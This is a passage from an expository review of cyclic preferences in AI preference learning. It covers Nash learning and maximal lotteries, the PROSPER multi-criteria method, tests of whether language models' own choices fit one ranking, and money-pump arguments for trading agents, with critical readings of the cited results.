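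They argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than RLHF does. In their example, three groups of raters produce a cycle in which each response beats the next about two thirds of the time. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of raters, the maximal lottery gives the responses nearly equal weights, while a model that maximises the reward always writes the same one. But this comparison uses RLHF without a penalty. With the RLHF formula from the reward-model section, a β of 10 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, the probabilities would be 40%, 33% and 27%. The lottery and RLHF differ much more in the three-option example, where the same β makes the model write A 97% of the time.

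### What the summarisation test showed

Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarise online posts and used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. The best Nash-MD version beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons and also beat each of the other 12 models. PaLM 2 Large's preferences contained a cycle among three weaker models, but the margins were tiny. RLHF beat plain self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, self-play beat another Nash-MD version in 50.1%, and that version beat RLHF in 50.1%.

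The choice of opponent mattered a lot. A model trained only against the original model beat it 94% of the time, but beat the RLHF model only 15% of the time. This is probably because a model learns little more from an opponent that nearly always loses. An opponent that changes during training would solve this problem even if preferences were transitive, so the result is not evidence that handling cycles helps. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that their method is better than RLHF, since the two methods trained on different kinds of model.

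### Why several criteria break the minimax theorem

A judge can compare responses separately on criteria such as accuracy and vividness. This removes cycles that come from switching criteria between comparisons, but preferences on a single criterion may still be cyclic. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a model that does well against any opponent on any criterion.

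The minimax theorem no longer applies to this game. Suppose response X always beats Y on accuracy, and Y always beats X on vividness. The opponent chooses a mix of responses, and the learner's payoff is the lower of its win rates on the two criteria.

- If the learner must choose first, it can do no better than half X and half Y. The opponent then always writes X, and the learner wins only 25% of the time on accuracy.
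- If the opponent must choose first, the learner copies its mix and gets 50% on both criteria.

With a single criterion, the order of play does not affect the value of the game. The proof for self-play relies on this, so it does not apply when there are several criteria.

The goal is still well defined when the learner chooses first. A Blackwell winner is a mix whose lowest win rate across all criteria and opponents is as high as possible. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) introduced the Blackwell winner and found that it outperformed the von Neumann winner in a user study on autonomous driving.

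The opponent in this definition is very powerful. In the earlier example of three responses judged on rigour, vividness and richness, each response is best on one criterion. The opponent can choose the criterion on which the learner's mix is weakest and write the best response for it, so no mix can guarantee a win rate above 17%. Training a language model to play such an opponent would also be expensive.

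### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

Zhang and colleagues limit the opponent by charging it for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, the value of a model π is

V(π) = min over k and π′ of [P_k(π, π′) + β KL(π′, π_ref)],

where P_k is the win rate on criterion k and π_ref is the reference model. A Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is a model with the highest possible V, averaged over prompts. Here, a higher β means a weaker opponent, and there is no penalty on the learner.

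With a single criterion and a reference model that writes all three options equally often, the three-option example gives 35% A, 16% B and 49% C when β is 0.01, and 52% A, 10% B and 38% C when β is 0.1. When β is 0.4 or higher, the winner always writes A. As in Nash learning, a strong enough penalty leads to the response that a reward model would rank first.

Focusing on the worst criterion can stall improvement on the others. Suppose a checklist asks whether the response is in English, and every response is. They all tie at 50%, so this criterion becomes the worst once the model scores above 50% on the others. Improving the others further then doesn't raise the objective.

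### How PROSPER computes it

The definition involves a learner, an opponent and a choice of criterion, but Zhang and colleagues show that only the learner needs training. Their algorithm, PROSPER, repeats these steps:

1. The current model and the reference model each write a few responses to a prompt, and a judge compares them on every criterion.
2. For each criterion, the program calculates the strongest opponent with a formula. The opponent gives each response y′ a probability proportional to π_ref(y′) × e^(−w/β), where w is the current model's win rate over y′ on that criterion. This raises the probability of responses that the current model loses to.
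3. The program selects the criterion with the lowest value, including the opponent's penalty. It never needs to consider a mix of criteria, because some single criterion is always at least as bad for the learner.
4. Each response's reward is its win rate against the opponent on that criterion.
5. The program adjusts the model by least squares, so that responses with higher rewards become more likely in proportion to the differences in reward.

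If the least-squares step is accurate, at least one of the models produced during training comes close to the highest possible value. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the number of rounds T, in proportion to 1/√T, apart from an error that is larger when the reference model rarely generates the responses that the best model would.

In the experiments, the program estimated the opponent from only two reference responses at a time. The strongest opponent it could find was therefore a weighted choice between those two, which is much weaker than the opponent in the theory.

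### Cycles with and without separate criteria

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judging responses on separate criteria removes cycles. They used 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements. Qwen3-14B compared responses from a smaller Qwen model, either on the whole checklist at once or on one item at a time. Cycles were frequent with both methods when enough responses were compared. Judging one item at a time reduced how often cycles occurred and how often there was no Condorcet winner, but it did not eliminate either problem.

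The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The rate for separate judgements is an average over items, but a prompt with ten items has ten chances of a cycle. PROSPER can encounter a cycle on any of them, so the share of prompts with at least one cyclic item would be more informative. Many responses probably also tie on a simple requirement, and ties alone make cycles rarer.

### What the training results show

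Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that scores each response on every checklist item and combines the scores with weights chosen by a language model. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One used a single overall judgement from the judge, and the other always used the reference model as the opponent. The AlpacaEval scores in the table are corrected for length.

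| Training | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, overall judgement | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

PROSPER has the best score in three of the four columns, but most of its gain has little to do with cycles. A version with a fixed opponent achieves 68 to 88% of the full method's improvement over the untrained model. In that version, each response has one score on each criterion, its win rate against the reference model, and scores cannot form a cycle. The remaining improvement is at most four points, and some of it may be noise, because Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed for training.

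In the comparison with RLCF, the methods differ in several ways at once, including how the judge compares responses and how the criteria are combined. The RLCF figures also come from a re-implementation by Zhang and colleagues. They describe the original RLCF model's performance as comparable, but it scored 28.1 on AlpacaEval with the length correction, while their version scored 17.2. PROSPER still scored higher than both.

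Arena-Hard is not an independent test of PROSPER either, because Zhang and colleagues used its scores to choose what share of response pairs to train on. They kept the pairs with the largest differences in reward, 15% in the first round and 17% in the second. On five other tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

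### The case against drawing at random

Even an exact maximal lottery may be a poor choice for the model's users. In the three-option example, half of them would get C, although 70% of raters prefer B to C. In the population of raters described in the reward-model section, a model that always writes A gives 40% of people their first choice and 20% their last, while the lottery gives 32% their first choice and 32% their last.

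The lottery and A tie in a direct comparison, but no other response can beat the lottery, whereas a competitor who always wrote C would beat A 60% of the time. This matters to a developer whose product is compared head-to-head with others, but much less to someone who wants a good answer and never sees the alternatives.

One defence of the lottery is that a developer often knows only the win rates, not the population behind them. Halpern and colleagues credit Nash learning with optimal welfare guarantees. These guarantees concern the worst case over possible populations, so the lottery can still do worse than A in this one. Another defence is that a lottery gives every group its preferred response some of the time, while a fixed choice may never give some groups theirs. This is reasonable for the style of a poem, but not for the dose of a medicine, where conflicting answers cannot all be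 right.

### Ranking models by equilibrium

Someone comparing language models can use the equilibrium without drawing a model at random. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats every model with a positive probability in the equilibrium as a winner. Its method, NashEval, finds a separate set of winners for each context, such as a type of task or a group of users. In the three-option example, all three options win, which is accurate but doesn't help much in choosing among them.

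NashEval has to estimate most of the win rates, because each voter sees only a few models. It corrects the estimates for how likely each set of models was to appear in the data. It also adds a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how much errors in the win rates can change it. A weaker penalty allows larger changes. The penalty that Munos and colleagues use would not work here, because it gives a positive probability to every model that the reference includes, and so would make them all winners. Ma and colleagues suggest a quadratic penalty, which can give some models zero probability, and an extra penalty for models that are expensive to run.

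Without such a penalty, the method is of little use for ranking all the models when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that they give a Condorcet winner all the probability. In the AlpacaEval study, the 20 models' direct comparisons formed no cycle once the judge had seen both orders, so the equilibrium would contain only the top model. To rank the other 19, an evaluator would have to remove the winner, solve the game again and repeat.

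## Whether language models' own choices are transitive

Researchers also ask language models to make choices of their own, for example between two possible events or two tasks. A preference here is only a pattern in a model's choices and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. If the choices fit one ranking, researchers can list the model's values in order and check whether people would approve of them. In the evidence so far, cycles are rare in the most capable models, but models' choices often don't fit one ranking with random errors.

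### A utility fitted to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In the conference version, they presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and used the share of answers favoring an outcome as its win rate. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so by default their program compares only about 9,000, selecting those predicted to be most informative.

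They then fitted a Thurstonian model, an older relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which gives

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The means put the outcomes in a ranking, and the variances let some outcomes have less settled utilities than others.

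For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a random baseline. Across the models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues also drew random triples of outcomes and estimated the probability of a preference cycle, which fell sharply as models grew and was below 1% for the largest. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

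A cycle rate depends heavily on the options, though. This list ranges from a ceramic coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle, so the outcomes in most triples are probably far apart, and in the AlpacaEval study cycles were most common among close options. The 500 outcomes also form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. The accuracy figure reflects only which option wins more often, so a single ranking can match nearly all of these majorities and still get the win rates badly wrong.

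### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out what they chose, because a model can state a preference without any consequence for itself. (This is a different team from the one behind *TrustJudge*.) In the main test of coherence, the model read two questions, named the one it preferred to answer, and then answered it. The 200 questions covered ten categories and came mostly from Quora. The design produced 900 comparisons per model, which form 2,400 triples.

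The share of triples with a cycle fell as capability rose (correlation −0.67, p < 0.01). Capability was measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the models' scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of this trend comes from order bias. The program put the two questions in a random order and did not average over both orders. A model that always picked the first question would therefore choose between questions at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six models with the strongest order bias, which would pick the same position at least 76% of the time when the questions were equally attractive. For the remaining 14, the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, was −0.43 (p = 0.13). The ordinary correlation was still −0.60 (p = 0.02), perhaps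 because a few extreme models strongly influence it. With only 14 models, a Spearman correlation of −0.43 is compatible with a strong trend or with none.

The trend was weaker still when the models chose between tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with a correlation of −0.25 (p = 0.42, n = 13) without the most order-biased models.

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it, including order bias. That is fair if the model's answers will be used unfiltered. But an unfiltered cycle is not enough evidence for a claim about the model's values, because averaging over both orders of the options might remove it.

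Randomness can also produce cycles when each pair is compared only once, even if a single ranking explains all the win rates. Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 90%, which fits the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly. If we take one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle about 11% of the time. More capable models in the study also had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51), which alone would reduce these accidental cycles. The six most capable models also all reasoned before answering, at least some of the time. On these questions, order bias averaged 94 Elo points among reasoning models and 230 among the others. So more capable models may show fewer cycles as much because their answers are steadier as because their preferences are better ordered.

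### Testing for one noisy ranking

If a model chose according to a single ranking with random errors, the errors should show no pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the US city with the larger population, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made the same kind of choice. The models saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings, several times each, with random letters as labels.

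The test measures how far the win rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. It lists the items by average win rate, then takes every three items i, j and k in that order and calculates

max(P(i, j), P(j, k)) − P(i, k),

counting negative results as zero. The deficit is the average over all triples. In the variant of the three-option example in which A beats C 60% of the time, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, even though there is no cycle.

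The measure can also miss a cycle. If C beat A in 61% of comparisons in the original example instead of 60%, C's average win rate would be slightly higher than B's. The order would then be A, C, B, and the deficit would be zero.

Even if the true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a limited number of answers will produce some deficit by chance. Chawla and colleagues estimate how much to expect:

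1. They fit a curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
2. They simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data.
3. They calculate the deficit in each simulated set and compare it with the real one.

The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In the Moral Machine, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

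The differences varied greatly in size. When Chawla and colleagues ran the test separately for each combination of wording and order, the typical excess over the simulations was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, a shortfall of about nine percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, statistically significant but too small to matter.

Chawla and colleagues take the separate tests as evidence that neither wording nor order explains the result. But order bias can create a deficit when the order is fixed. Suppose A and B are equally good, C beats each of them in 58% of comparisons, and being shown first adds 15 percentage points to an option's win rate. If the options always appear in alphabetical order, A beats B in 65% of comparisons, and A and B each beat C in 57%. A's win rate over C should then be at least 65%, so order bias alone produces a deficit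 of 0.08. The pooled test balances the two orders but mixes four wordings. Fixing the wording and averaging over both orders would rule out both explanations.

The test also assumes that noise affects all items equally. Chawla and colleagues say it rules out the Thurstonian model, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A's utility is always slightly above B's, while C's is lower on average but varies enormously. Then A always beats B, and A and B might each beat C about 70% of the time. The average utilities and the average win rates both give the order A, B, C, yet the deficit is 0.3. A large deficit is therefore compatible with a single ranking if some items' utilities vary much more than others', but a cycle, like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is incompatible with a single ranking unless it comes from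 sampling error.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it drew one of several transitive rankings at random each time. Its pooled answers can therefore form cycles, just as the pooled votes of raters can even when each rater is consistent. They suspect that models behave this way because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, but they make no claim about what happens inside the model.

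Their mixture has up to five rankings. Ranking k has a weight π_k and gives each item i a score θ_ik. If an answer draws ranking k, the probability that i beats j is

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)),

where α_k is the share of answers that amount to a coin flip. The overall win rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by π_k.

To check whether the extra rankings were useful, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. They did this five times, hiding each pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

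The table gives the effective number of rankings in each fit, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. A dagger marks the four fits that Chawla and colleagues flag because the fitting procedure converged poorly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
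| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ranking has all or nearly all the weight in nine of the 28 fits. The highest numbers of rankings may be less reliable, because the method recovered up to four rankings well on artificial data but did worse with five, and two of the fits are close to five. For jokes and cities, most models have more than one ranking in the table, but the extra rankings barely improved prediction, so some of them may not be real.

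All nine of these cases failed the deficit test even though they fit a single ranking, so the mixture model doesn't fully explain their violations. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excesses, at 0.077. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models that know little about half-lives settle on a single uninformative ranking.

On the Moral Machine, the rankings sometimes correspond to recognisable moral views. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. People's answers split into three rankings. The largest (59% weight) resembles Gemma's, while another (26%) favours saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

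The same method also finds several rankings in questions of fact, where differences in values cannot explain them. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ranking. Two of its other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, place Denver third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. It also resembles the Thurstonian example above, with Denver as the option whose utility varies enormously. A mixture of rankings therefore isn't enough to show that a model holds several sets of values.

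### A test of moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations, one noisy ranking and a mixture, on the same set of choices. They used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle they used six one-sentence descriptions of a violation, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats. They sorted the descriptions by severity into six blocks, each containing one violation of each principle, which gives 21 pairs per block.

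Five models chose the morally worse violation in every pair, once in each presentation order. Five models, six blocks and two orders make 60 sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues did not sample answers. They read off the probabilities that a model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word, with reasoning switched off, and applied three tests:

| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
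| One noisy ranking | Some ranking agrees with the more likely choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, applied firmly | The same, with a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | Some mix of the 5,040 possible rankings gives all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test requires the win rates around any three options to add up to at most 200%. The three-option example fails because it exceeds this limit. It also fails the test for one noisy ranking because it is a cycle.

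Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only a partial and unstable order, and that one ranking describes this order better than a mixture of rankings does. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them firmly. Wasson and colleagues argue that a model whose choices fit no ranking cannot be weighing moral values against one another, however sensible its explanations sound. Choices that do fit a ranking don't prove that a model is weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could also produce a ranking.

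The result for one noisy ranking is better than the 40% failure rate suggests. If coin flips decided all 21 pairs, only 0.24% of sets would pass. A single cycle is enough to fail a set, and most of the 24 failing sets have only one or two. The paper lists 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.9%. In Gupta and Kumar's study of judges, too, many articles had a cycle even though a low share of triples were cyclic.

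The low pass rate for mixtures is weak evidence against them, because that test allows almost no error. Suppose a model chooses A over B with a probability of 99%, B over C with 99%, and A over C with 95%. It clearly follows the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings gives these numbers, because the last would have to be at least 98%. This happened with Llama 4, where one set passed the 90% test but none passed the mixture test. Regenwetter's test of human choices, by contrast, allowed for sampling error.

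A model can also pass a transitivity test when its answers depend mostly on presentation order. In the fifth block, both of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sets of choices passed because each fit a single ranking, but reversing the presentation order almost exactly reversed the ranking. For 20 of the 21 pairs, Gemini's answer depended on position rather than on which violation was there. Across all models and blocks, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

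When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the mixture test and the test for one noisy ranking. These four produced very similar rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging and say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. But in their table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

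Averaging over blocks combines choices about different violations and can create a ranking that no block has. It also moves probabilities towards 50%, which makes the mixture test easier to pass. But averaging over the two presentation orders is the usual correction for order bias. Averaging the two orders only within each block would show how much of the agreement comes from removing that bias.

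### Few cycles and several rankings

A model can follow several rankings without its majority choices forming a cycle. Suppose it follows the ranking A, B, C in 70% of its answers and C, A, B in the other 30%. Then A always beats B, and A and B each beat C in 70% of comparisons. These are the same win rates as in the Thurstonian example, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish a model with two rankings from one with a single option whose utility varies. In either case, the majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C and contain no cycles, but the deficit is 0.3.

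Mazeika and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues. Cycles may well become rarer as models improve, while the remaining violations keep a structure that simple random error would not produce. A cycle rate below 1% shows that one ranking predicts most of a model's majority choices, but not that the ranking determines each answer. The two studies also cover different models, since the rate below 1% applies only to the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, and Chawla and colleagues tested none above 35 billion parameters.

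The disagreement about mixtures comes mostly from differences in method. Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture of several rankings predicts pooled answers better than a single ranking, and it often does. Wasson and colleagues test whether a mixture reproduces the probabilities almost exactly, separately for each presentation order. Order bias and small irregularities count against a mixture in their test, though it can still predict well despite them.

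### What one user receives

Someone who asks a question normally gets one answer and never sees the win rates. In the example with two rankings, a report of the model's preferences would rank A above C, but 30% of the people who ask will hear that C is better.

Asking about all three pairs doesn't necessarily help. If the user asks about each pair in a separate conversation and each answer is based on a newly drawn ranking, there is a 21% chance (1 × 0.7 × 0.3) that the answers form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. That is not far below the 25% chance for coin flips. So about a fifth of these users would receive contradictory advice, even though the model's majority choices contain no cycle. A user who acts on each answer in turn, for example by swapping one asset for another, can lose money, as the next section explains.

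Asking each question many times, in both orders, and taking the majority answer would reliably give A, B, C. For the population of Denver, this is probably the best a user can do without looking it up. For a moral question, the majority answer hides that the model would often have answered differently, and many people may share the minority answer. A single answer doesn't tell the user which of these situations they are in.

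## What cyclic preferences cost an agent that trades

An agent with cyclic preferences loses money if it pays to act on them. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a man choosing among three academic jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in both cases he values the better title more than the extra $500. But he prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more, so his preferences form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

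*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the story with a corrupt dean who charges $20 for each change of contract. If the man starts with B, he pays $20 for A, another $20 for C, and another $20 to get B back. After ten rounds he has made 30 trades and paid $600, and he still holds B. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. If the dean instead charged 1% of the man's remaining money for each trade, ten rounds would take 26% of what he started with.

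The pump has three main premises:

- The man pays for every strict preference.
- He looks only at the trade in front of him.
- The dean keeps offering trades.

The money-pump argument also has less obvious premises. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that the agent must be able to trade the options, and that past trades must not change what it prefers now. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* questions whether there is always a payment small enough for the agent to accept. That is a fair objection to a general proof, but a trading program avoids exploitation this way only if its preferences are worth less to it than the smallest fee anyone would bother to charge.

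### Pumps without a stable cycle

A program that ranks an option above itself can lose money without any cycle, because it will pay to swap A for an identical A. An agent that chooses randomly can also lose money. Suppose it accepts trades at the win rates in the three-option example, whatever the fee, and the other trader repeats each offer until the agent accepts. A round then takes an average of 1/0.8 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.7 = 4.3 offers. Ten rounds take about 43 offers instead of 30, but the agent still pays 30 fees.

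The same thing happens to the model in the previous section that followed the ranking A, B, C in 70% of its answers and C, A, B in the rest. Its majority choices contain no cycle, but if it draws a new ranking for every offer, ten rounds take about 58 offers. Even with only two options, an agent that prefers B to C in 70% of its answers will pay to swap them back and forth, with two fees for every 4.8 offers on average. The agent can prevent this by storing one answer for each pair and reusing it, but the stored answers may still form a cycle.

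### Foresight

In 1986, Frederic Schick objected that someone who foresees the exploitation can refuse to trade. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) makes this objection precise with backward induction, in which the agent works out its last choice first and then reasons back to the present.

Suppose the dean will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as the man refuses one. At the third offer, the man would hold C and pay to trade it for B. He can predict this at the second offer, when he holds A. Accepting C would leave him holding B and $60 poorer, so he would refuse and keep A. At the first offer, he therefore expects to end up with A for $20, which he prefers to keeping B, so he accepts and makes only that trade.

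Rabinowicz then shows that a persistent dean can defeat this strategy. There are again three offers, but now the dean repeats any offer that the man refuses. The man always accepts the last offer, because he prefers the next contract in the cycle to the one he holds. At the second offer, he knows he will accept the third whatever he does, so accepting now adds one trade to his total. That extra trade leaves him with a contract he prefers to the one he would otherwise end up with, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so he makes all three trades and ends up with B, $60 poorer.

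This argument assumes that the man would still trust himself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids that assumption with what he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Adapted to a man who holds B, it consists of three offers, and the dean leaves as soon as the man accepts one:

1. Pay $20 to keep B.
2. Swap B for C.
3. Swap B for A.

The man would accept the third offer, because he prefers A to B. So at the second offer he is choosing between C and A, and he takes C. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between getting C and paying $20 for B. He prefers to pay for B, although he could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers. Since he accepts the first offer, the argument never relies on what he would do after a mistake.

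Here the man pays only once, but Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the loss can be as large as the exploiter likes. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight objection differently, using the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. Foresight therefore protects an agent from the original pump, but not from every money pump.

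### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can escape a money pump by being resolute, that is, by choosing a plan and following it even when a later offer looks better. A resolute agent in the Upfront Money Pump would plan to keep B and refuse all three offers.

Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice as replies to the money-pump argument. If the man still prefers A when the third offer comes, refusing it means acting against his preference. If making the plan changes his preferences so that he no longer wants A, he escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show he should do. Rabinowicz is more sympathetic and accepts that a resolute agent can avoid the pump, as long as it can pick an acceptable outcome when it considers all of them together. But he regards resoluteness as useful self-control, not a requirement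 of rationality.

This dispute matters less for software, because a programmer can make a trading agent follow a plan whether or not the plan is rational. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that even the money pumps that work against agents with foresight assume that a choice depends only on the options still available. That assumption need not hold for an agent with a record of its trades.

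The details of the rule matter, though. Suppose the agent never pays for anything it has already given up. If it starts with B, it buys A and then C, but refuses to buy B back. The rule limits its loss to $40 but leaves it with C, which it likes less than B. Stopping after one trade would leave it with A, which it prefers to B, though it would still rather have C.

### When a cycle may be reasonable

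Someone can have cyclic preferences for understandable reasons. David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. It assumes that people care about what they would have received from the option they turned down. Each option in the table is a gamble whose prize depends on which of three equally likely events happens.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
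| **A** | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| **B** | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| **C** | $10 | $30 | $20 |

All three gambles give an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30, so a person who cares only about the prize is indifferent among them. But someone who chooses A over B misses out on $10 in event 1 or 2, while someone who chooses B misses out on $20 in event 3. If missing out on $20 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $10, A is the better choice. The same reasoning favours B over C and C over A.

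It isn't obviously foolish to avoid regret that one can foresee. A defender of transitivity can reply that the regret is part of the outcome. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as different whenever it can be rational to prefer one to the other. If regret is a reasonable concern, getting A after turning down B is then a different outcome from getting A after turning down C, and the cycle disappears. This reply may show that the person is rational, but they still lose money on fees if they keep paying to swap gambles.

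Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, also from 1982, allows cycles without referring to regret. It replaces the usual score for each option with a number φ(x, y) for each pair, where φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). A lottery p is better than a lottery q exactly when

Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sum covers every pair of outcomes. The General Preference Model's score has the same skew-symmetry. If φ is the margin, the best lottery in the three-option example is the maximal lottery described earlier. An agent that holds this lottery won't pay to exchange it for anything else. But after the draw it holds a single option, which it would again pay to replace.

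Rabinowicz gives a case with 100 options and 100 criteria. Each option is better than the one before it on 99 criteria, yet the first is also better than the last on 99 criteria. Preferring whichever option is better on 99 of the 100 criteria seems reasonable, but it produces cyclic preferences. He concludes that an agent with such preferences can lose money even with foresight, but that this alone doesn't prove the preferences irrational, because the reasons behind them also matter. *There are no coherence theorems* similarly disputes the common claim that theorems show that agents who don't maximise expected utility pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards.

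### Which premises a learned agent meets

Most of the systems in the earlier sections can't lose money this way because they don't own anything. An LLM judge with cyclic preferences, for example, produces a bad leaderboard. The financial risk begins when a developer connects a model to an account and lets it trade.

A program that sends each offer to a comparator and accepts whenever the new option wins fully meets the first two premises. It doesn't plan, and it may have no record of earlier trades. A language-model agent that can see its past trades may notice the cycle, but it loses this protection if each offer starts a new conversation. Whether the agent pays to act on every preference depends on its instructions, and a minimum gain per trade or a limit on total fees would cap the loss.

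The third premise requires another trader to find the cycle, own the options and keep making offers. That is a lot of work to gain $20 from one professor, but it may be worthwhile if thousands of copies of a model have the same preferences and test questions cost little to run.

Several transitive agents that share an account can be as vulnerable to exploitation as one cyclic agent. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who own their property jointly. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can sell y to the wife in exchange for x, then z to the husband in exchange for y, and finally x back to the wife in exchange for z, charging a fee each time. The couple ends up with x again after paying three fees, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. A developer who lets two different models trade from one account creates the same problem, and testing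 each model separately would not reveal it.

There is little evidence about actual trading. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have offered a language-model agent a full series of such trades and measured what it paid. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025) for the observation that money pumps can exploit language models' intransitive preferences, but this does not show that a model would actually pay for a whole round of trades.

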